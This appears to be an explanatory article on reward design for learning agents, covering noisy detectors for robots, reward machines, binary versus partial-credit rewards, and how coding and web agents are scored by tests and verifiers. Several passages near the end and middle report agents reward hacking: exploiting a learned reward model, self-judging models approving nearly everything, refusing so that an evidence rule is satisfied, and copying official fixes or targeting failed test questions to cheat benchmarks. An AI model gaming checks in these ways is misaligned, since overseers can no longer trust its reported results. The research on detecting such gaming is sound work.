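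| False reports | Within 75 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 steps | 53% | over 99.99% |

For the task *eventually green*, these are also the chances that a robot that never moves receives the full reward. Even with a detector that is right 99.9% of the time, this happens in 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

That can change which policy is best. Suppose the task is *(not blue) until green*, and a robot that sets out needs 50 steps and is equally likely to end on green or blue. Under the binary reward, setting out earns about 0.52, including occasional false detections of green on the way, while standing still earns 0.63.

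Tasks with several stages are harder to complete by accident. A motionless robot completes "red, then green" only if the detector falsely reports red and later falsely reports green. If each colour is falsely reported once in 1,000 steps on average, this happens in 26% of 1,000-step episodes. But the robot can also do the easy stage properly and wait for a false report of the hard one.

False alarms about a forbidden region end good episodes early. If a detector wrongly reports blue at one step in 200, a robot that takes 200 steps to reach green and never touches blue will do so without a false alarm in only about 37% of episodes. Its average three-valued reward is about −0.27.

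An alarm ends the episode, so an alarm rate of 10% per step works like a discount factor of 0.9 and reduces the expected reward of long trips the most. In the four-state example, this makes the quick gamble look better than the slow but certain option.

Independent errors are easier to handle. If the program requires two reports of green in a row, the motionless robot's 63% drops to about 0.1%. This doesn't help with a camera that reads a reflection on the floor as green, because the error repeats for as long as the robot stands there.

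Average accuracy is also a poor guide, because training pushes the robot towards whatever earns reward. A detector that mistakes one square in 1,000 for green is about 99.9% accurate, but the robot can learn to drive to that square and collect the reward in every episode. The tests that check whether a program works are detectors too, and they can pass a broken program or reject a working one.

### Acting on uncertain labels

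Detector errors also corrupt the agent's record of its progress. In the coffee errand, one false report of coffee moves the reward machine to its second stage, and the robot heads to the office without any coffee. Even if the reward is correct, the robot is following the wrong part of its policy.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats unreliable detection as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent gets only indirect evidence about the state. The agent is unsure which propositions hold, and therefore which stage of the task it has reached. The paper shows pitfalls in naive approaches and proposes algorithms that use the task's structure despite uncertain labels.

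Suppose a robot looks ten times at an object that has a 10% chance of being a coffee machine. If the extra looks reveal nothing new, the chance is still 10%, because the robot is looking at the same object each time. A program can easily get this wrong by treating every look as a separate chance of finding coffee, which gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, first uses Bayes' rule to turn each sensor reading into a probability that the event really happened. This probability can be much lower than the detector's accuracy. Their office is a 12 × 9 grid. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on any of the 108 squares, only one has coffee, and the detector is wrong 1% of the time on every square. A report of coffee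 is then correct only 48% of the time, because the 107 squares without coffee together produce slightly more false reports than the one with coffee produces true ones.

A program then searches for a short set of rules that explains the recorded runs. It is penalized for each run it leaves unexplained, so it can ignore a doubtful run if explaining it would make the machine much more complicated. When the agent produces a run that the current machine probably does not accept, the program learns a new machine.

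In tests with several noise levels, Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with handwritten reward machines and better than a recurrent network. However, Parac and colleagues assume that the agent receives correct signals about whether it has reached the goal, so the noise affects its beliefs about its progress but not its reward.

### Learning labels from rewards

Pannacci and colleagues also rely on a correct reward and use it to train the detector. Their first environment is a grid with items such as an egg, a pickaxe, a door and lava, and the agent sees it only as an image. Suppose the task is to visit the egg, the pickaxe and the door in that order without touching lava. If the agent receives −1, the last image must show the agent on lava, since nothing else can violate the task's formula.

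The program applies this reasoning to whole episodes. A neural network estimates the probability that each proposition is true in each image. A probabilistic version of the task's automaton then predicts the reward at each step, and training adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors.

One task may not be enough to identify the propositions. If the task were "reach the egg or the apple", a detector that swapped the two names would predict every reward correctly. Pannacci and colleagues therefore train one detector on 10,000 formulas. These are the average total rewards, next to those of an agent with the true labels:

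| Environment and tasks | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, parallel sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Grid, longer avoidance tasks | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| Continuous plane, parallel sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Continuous plane, more parallel sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Continuous plane, avoidance | −0.008 | 0.002 |

On the grid, the detector became reliable after only about 5% of the training run. On the plane, its accuracy passed 95% but did not reach 100% for parallel sequences. The agent still lost very little on most tasks, although by the arithmetic above an error rate of a few per cent per step would be disastrous. One reason is that the true labels still determined the reward. Another is probably that the errors occur near the edges of zones, when the agent has nearly arrived anyway. The paper attributes these errors to the difficulty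 of judging whether the agent is close enough to a zone.

The last row has nothing to do with labels. Both agents failed, so a better detector would not have helped.

### When the detector also pays the reward

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues train an agent without a correct reward. They first train a detector on labelled recordings, then use it both to track progress on the task and to calculate the reward.

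The harder environment has a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. The experimenters steered the arm by hand to make 350 recordings, none of which involved more than one box. For a simpler grid world, they used 5,000 recordings of random movement.

A robot arm almost never lifts a box by accident, so the reward is very sparse even with a perfect detector. The method therefore also learns from the recordings how close each state is to making each proposition true, and how close to making it false. It combines these estimates by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", then uses the result for potential-based shaping.

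The arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order and did so in every test episode, although no recording showed this. When the task was to hold up the red box for as long as possible, its average return was 1,538, compared with 736 for the best recording. It did less well at finding and lifting the green box, which might be in a closed drawer, with a return of 0.61 out of 1. Without shaping, it scored 0 on all three tasks. The experimenters scored these tests with the true labels, so the successes are not just errors by the agent's own detector.

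A comparison agent used the same recordings to learn a model that predicts the reward for each whole task. In the drawer tasks, it earned high rewards from this model but none under the true labels. The agent was reward hacking, meaning it had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as success. The recordings contain examples of a lifted box but none of three boxes lifted in order, so they provide much more training data for a model of single propositions than for a model of the whole task.

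Li, Klassen and colleagues note that ambiguity in the propositions is still a risk. If the detector mistook a nudged box for a lifted one, the formula would not stop the arm from nudging boxes. The method also needs labelled recordings. A handwritten function labelled them in these experiments, but people might have to label a real robot's recordings.

### A toaster and a herd of drones

The toast-placing arm from 2016 is a physical robot that learned from a temporal formula, although its reward was a graded score instead of a binary one. Li and colleagues avoided the detector problem by defining boxes in space around the table, the toaster and its slot, and tracking the gripper with a motion-capture system. They removed the toaster during training, so the arm could pass through the toaster's usual position and lose points without breaking anything. The robot practised for 80 rounds of ten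 runs, each about six seconds long, for a total of about 80 minutes of movement.

The arm succeeded in all ten trials, which is encouraging, but a robot with a true success rate of 74% would also do so about one time in 20. The formula's propositions also cover only the gripper's position and whether it is open, not the bread, so a run with an empty gripper could satisfy it.

A decade later, Sharpless and colleagues ran their trained policies on small drones and a four-legged robot. In the herding task, one drone and the four-legged robot divided the work in a way the experimenters had not programmed. The drone flew through a narrow gap to collect three other drones, which moved away from anything that came near. The four-legged robot waited on the far side, stepped aside as the herd came through, and then moved to stop it from spreading out.

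The paper describes the hardware trials and shows photographs and videos of them, but it gives success rates only for simulation, with 256 starting positions. The propositions again concern positions and collisions, which the policies could determine from live data about the robots' state. Neither experiment tests whether a robot can recognise its propositions in camera images, and the detectors trained on images or recordings worked only in simulation.

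### Finding the source of a failure

When an agent fails, an experimenter with a simulator can retrain it with the true labels, as Pannacci and colleagues did. If the agent then succeeds, the detector was the problem. False greens, false alarms and reflections on the floor are all detector problems, and rewriting the formula with the same propositions does not remove them.

If the agent still fails, the next step is to check the verdicts on a few runs by hand. This can reveal limits of the logic that better sensors for the same propositions would not remove, such as a plain *always not blue* formula, which no run can confirm, or a locked door that the trace does not record.

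The trap in MID passes both checks, since the robot is in MID and the formula correctly counts the run as a failure. The fault is in how the algorithm divided the task. The empty gripper would also pass the first check, because the labels for the gripper can be perfect and still contain no information about the bread. It would fail the second only if the person checking looks in the toaster.

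## Coding and tool-using agents judged pass or fail

Labeling success or failure is easier for a coding agent than for a robot. The coding agent works in a folder of program files, where a large language model chooses each tool call, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. When the agent stops, a program runs a set of tests on the files. Companies now train language models with a reward of 1 if every test passes.

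### A bug fix as a goal and a constraint

SWE-bench is a collection of repair tasks taken from open-source Python projects. One task concerns a function that solves xⁿ = a modulo p, meaning that xⁿ and a must leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out, for example when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17.

The agent receives the bug report and the project as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests behind each task:

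- **Goal tests** fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the bug.
- **Regression tests** pass both before and after the fix, which shows that other features still work.

The agent succeeds only if both sets of tests pass in full. The task is *eventually (submitted and fixed and intact)*, where *submitted* means that the agent has handed in its work, which it can do only once, *fixed* means that all the goal tests pass, and *intact* means that all the regression tests pass. An agent that changes nothing fails because the bug is still there, even though the project is intact.

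The constraint is weaker than *always not blue*, because it applies only at submission. The agent may break parts of the project while it works, as long as it repairs them before submitting. The tests check only the final code, so they can't enforce a rule about intermediate steps, such as never sending the code to an outside server.

### Laguna's reward chain

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company turns pass-or-fail verdicts into rewards. Poolside built its training tasks from about 236,000 commits (recorded changes) to public projects. Each commit supplies the problem, the tests and a reference solution. It kept a task only if the reference solution passed the tests and an empty solution failed them. After further filters, 30,000 to 60,000 tasks remained.

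At the end of each attempt, a program runs a fixed list of checks, and the first one that applies determines the reward.

| Check, in order | Reward |
|---|---|
| The attempt contains a malformed tool call or message | −0.1 |
| The agent stopped before making a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 0 |
| The tests fail | 0 |
| The tests pass | 1 |

Any step whose tool call causes an error also receives a penalty of 0.05, which applies only to the text the model wrote in that step. The same chain is used for command-line tasks, where a script checks the final state of the system, and for mathematics problems, where the answer must match exactly.

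This is close to the binary reward. An agent that breaks an existing feature gets 0, the same as one that runs out of time, whereas the three-valued reward would give it −1. Poolside also penalises bad form and giving up early, but so lightly that a rise of one percentage point in the success rate offsets a rise of ten points in the rate of giving up.

The second check can penalize a correct solution, though. An agent that correctly fixes a one-line bug in fewer than the minimum number of calls gets −0.1, because the chain stops before the tests. Poolside accepts this to discourage agents from quitting before they have checked their work.

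The finished models solved 74.6% and 69.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that engineers had reviewed. These scores also reflect the earlier training stages, in which the models learned by imitation.

### When every attempt fails

The model makes several attempts at each task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts (Poolside weights this average by attempt length). If two of eight equally long attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

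If all eight attempts in a group fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of groups. The long warehouse routes had the same problem. To address it, Poolside drops the tasks that its starting model always or never solved, and samples the harder remaining tasks more often.

Dropping a task saves computing time but doesn't teach the model to do it. When every attempt fails, *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) brings in a second, frozen model as a teacher, which takes over from a late point in one of the failed attempts. If the teacher completes the task, the program looks for the earliest point on the teacher's route from which the student can finish alone. The student then learns from the teacher's steps up to that point and from its own successful ending.

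A small student model trained with this method succeeded on 94.8% of household tasks in a text-based simulator, compared with 59.4% under ordinary training on groups of attempts. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 77.3%, compared with 71.6%. Like DiRL, the method needs an environment that a program can reset to an earlier state. It also needs a teacher that can solve at least some of the tasks.

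### Ten criteria at 90% each

Many tasks have no test suite, so a designer lists criteria and requires the agent to meet all of them. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, write this as a product:

R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K

Each v is 1 if the agent meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single 0 makes the reward 0. This is the binary reward for a formula whose parts are joined by "and".

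If an agent meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

| Criteria | All met, at 90% each | All met, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

When each of ten criteria is met 90% of the time, the rate of full success depends on how often they fail together. If all ten always fail together, for instance because the agent misread the request, the agent fully succeeds 90% of the time. If exactly one fails in every attempt, the agent never fully succeeds. The average share of criteria met is 90% in every case.

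Tian and colleagues call the product "exponentially sparse" and acknowledge that this makes exploration difficult. They point out that each failure still comes with the name of the failed criterion, which helps people repair the tasks. They did not train a model with this reward.

### Partial credit can hold a model back

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, shows that rewarding each criterion separately, an obvious remedy, can slow learning.

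Suppose a response has to meet an easy condition and a hard one. Before training, 60% of the model's responses meet only the easy one, 2% meet both, and the rest meet neither. Partial credit pays 0.5 for each condition. In the study's simplest setting, training raises a response's score, which determines its probability, at a rate equal to

probability × (reward − average reward).

Treating each kind of response as a single output gives these rates at the start of training:

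| | Average reward | Rate for "easy only" | Rate for "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 | 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.0136 |
| All or nothing | 0.02 | 0.6 × (−0.02) = −0.012 | 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 |

With partial credit, the score for the half-correct response rises about eight times as fast as the score for the fully correct one, because the model produces the half-correct response much more often, even though it earns less. Once nearly all responses are half-correct, the average reward is close to 0.5. The half-correct response then has almost no advantage, and the model produces the fully correct one too rarely to learn from it. All-or-nothing reward lowers the half-correct response's score from the start.

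Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at first. The proof covers a simplified model with one prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. The result concerns only the speed of learning, because full success has the highest reward under both schemes.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on ordinary prompts with two added conditions, such as starting the response with a verb. When one condition was noticeably easier at first, the model sometimes learned only that condition with partial credit, but learned both with all-or-nothing reward. When the model was about equally likely to meet either condition at first, both types of reward tended to work well.

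All-or-nothing reward works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If it never does, every attempt earns 0, while partial credit still gives it something to learn from. The starting probabilities don't fully determine which reward works. In some of the experiments, one condition was much easier at first, yet the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where all-or-nothing reward failed. A designer can measure the starting probabilities with little compute, but would still have to try both rewards.

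Partial credit also helps when the judge is a language model that makes mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares one verdict on a whole response with the average of separate verdicts on each checklist item. Averaging cancels some errors, but it also rewards incomplete work. The paper calls this second effect the relaxation gap, defined as the share of items met minus the all-or-nothing reward. A response that meets nine items out of ten has a gap of 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

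Their theorem gives conditions under which the checklist is guaranteed to produce a more accurate training signal than the single verdict. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on each of ten items, and its errors are independent. For responses that meet two items, the checklist is guaranteed to be better if the single verdict wrongly accepts such responses at least 8% of the time. For responses that meet nine, the threshold is 76%. The checklist is therefore safest for responses that are mostly wrong and riskiest for near misses, which earn almost full reward.

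Checklist rewards raised scores on a standard test of instruction following by up to 11.1 percentage points. But when a model judged its own responses without safeguards, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its true score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. These results are consistent with the Princeton results, where exact rules checked the conditions, so averaging had no errors to cancel.

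### Rules about the order of tool calls

Final tests and checklists give little information about how the agent reached its result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies temporal logic to the sequence of tool calls. One of its rules is *always (search implies eventually cite)*, which means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Other rules can refer to data, for example by requiring every name in the answer to appear in some tool's output.

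A program can check the rules before each tool call and block the call if it would definitely break one. An "eventually" rule stays undecided until the run ends. Blocking a call with a warning, then allowing it if the agent repeats it, improved compliance for five of the seven models tested. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four models.

For a finished run, each rule has a weight and the compliance score is

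1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

In one task, the agent must send the even numbers in a list to one tool and any odd ones to another, then combine the results with a third. The rules have a total weight of 46.5, so an agent that breaks rules weighing 9.3 in total scores 0.8. Each rule counts as either kept or broken, so the score, unlike quantitative semantics, doesn't measure how narrowly the agent missed a rule.

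The weights matter because one early arithmetic mistake makes every later number wrong, which can break several rules at once. Elkoussy and Perez therefore give low weight to rules that check exact values and roughly 73% of the total weight to rules that check the order and number of calls.

They also used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on 300 short tasks. It made 16 attempts at each. The reward had three parts:

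- half came from the compliance score;
- a quarter came from the answer, with 1 for a correct one and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format;
- a quarter came from how closely the calls matched a reference run, with the reward shrinking exponentially as more edits separated the two.

A run with a compliance score of 0.8, a wrong but well-formatted answer and an edit distance of 1 earns a reward of 0.4 + 0.025 + 0.092 ≈ 0.52. So although AgentLTL uses rules written in temporal logic, it trains on a graded score mixed with other terms, not on a binary verdict. An agent can also earn a good reward while breaking an important rule.

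The model improved on every group of test tasks:

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns left out of training (39 tasks) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names (39 tasks) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the patterns left out of training, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points, from 3 to 18 correct answers out of 39, and average compliance rose by 17.5 points. The compliance average doesn't show how many runs kept every rule. Because the comparison is between the model before and after training, it can't separate the effect of the temporal rules from that of the reward for correct answers or for matching the reference run.

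The gain on unfamiliar patterns is still good evidence that the model learned more than fixed sequences of calls. On the full benchmark, it also needed an average of 9.1 calls instead of 50.5. It never solved the tasks that combine nested loops with branching, before or after training. All the tools did simple arithmetic, and Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether the gains carry over to larger models and real tools.

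Their tests of untrained models show why answers and procedures need separate checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but scored only 0.735 for compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered 43.3% correctly and scored 0.874. In a separate experiment, models had to locate function definitions in public code projects. Many correct answers named things that no tool had returned, so the models had probably recalled them from training.

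An agent can also satisfy the rule against this, "every name in the answer appears in a tool's output", by refusing to answer, since a refusal contains no names, much as a robot that never moves satisfies *always not blue*. When the experimenters told the models to answer only from evidence, most of the improvement for the two larger models came from refusals.

### A login wall

An agent that shops on the web may find the right product and then reach a page that requires a password it doesn't have. The user gets nothing, although the agent made no mistake. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) handles this with two rewards. The outcome reward is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the number of points the agent earned on a list of criteria, divided by the number available. The shopping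 agent gets an outcome reward of 0 and a process reward of 1.

The process reward penalizes the agent for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt, but not for conditions it can't control, such as a closed business or an out-of-stock product.

The better reward for training, outcome or process, depends on whether the agent could have avoided the obstacle. Suppose a site blocks 30% of visits at random. One agent completes 80% of the unblocked tasks and another 60%, so their average outcome rewards are 0.56 and 0.42. The better agent still ranks higher, and the blocks only make learning slower. But if one shop requires a password and another doesn't, the outcome reward trains the agent to use the shop that doesn't. A process reward that never penalizes the agent for being stopped by a login wall removes that incentive.

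Language models make these judgments from screenshots, so some are wrong. The team compared its own program, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier ones on 140 human-labelled runs.

| Program | Failures it accepted as successes | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% |

Wrongly accepted failures are more dangerous in training than wrongly rejected successes, because the agent can learn to produce them. On a second set of 106 runs, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failures. Giving WebVoyager a newer language model reduced the share of failures it accepted from 45% to 10%, but it then rejected 44% of the successes.

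Rosset and colleagues also check for side effects that the criteria don't mention. If the user asked for a product and the agent also bought a warranty, the outcome counts as a failure. No list of criteria could name every unwanted purchase in advance, so the program checks each run for side effects in a separate pass.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

Software tests give firmer verdicts than screenshots, but they are still an incomplete statement of the task. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

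- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of the code that a correct repair didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Since the auditors picked problems that the model often failed, the share is probably lower among the problems they didn't audit.

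One description asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called *get_annotation*, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. The tests for the modular arithmetic problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one, so an agent that made exactly the requested repair would also fail.

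Poolside's two-sided check would not catch either fault, because it tests only the original programmer's solution, which passes, and an empty one, which fails. Tian and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of mismatch by setting tasks that depended on private conventions. One agent passed 68% of attempts with a document explaining the conventions and none without it.

During training, a test like this gives correct work a reward of 0. If no attempt passes, Poolside's filter drops the task. If a few attempts pass because the agent guessed the right function name, training rewards the guess.

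GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option called *edit_only* that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the option from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks have "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers most often chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of all the tasks, while the automated review put the share at 4.1%.

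### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also pass good tests by looking up the solution instead of working it out. Poolside found that all four benchmarks it used allowed this. In some tasks, the project folder still contained the project's later history, including the official fix. An agent with web access could also search for the fix online. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models were copying solutions from project histories.

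*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines such passes on five agent benchmarks. Confirmed violations generally became more common with successive model releases, up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models had different levels of access to project histories and the internet, which may explain part of the trend.

The shortcuts vary from model to model. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes agents whose job was to raise scores on various tests. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of the 36 recorded cheating cases. In 22 of these, the agent looked up which test questions had been answered incorrectly, wrote training examples to cover them, and ran the test again. GPT models rarely cheated. In three of their four cases, they repeated the same training recipe with different random seeds and kept the best result. No agent cheated on one of the tests,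 which covered mathematics.

When an agent copies the official repair, the final code is correct, so the run satisfies *eventually (submitted and fixed and intact)*. More or better tests of that code would not catch the copying. A designer who objects to it has to anticipate it and add a rule about the steps, such as *always not (reading a later commit)*. Poolside instead deleted the later history from the task folders, and found no significant cheating when it checked its evaluation runs with another program. An agent with web access could still find the official repair, because the projects are public.
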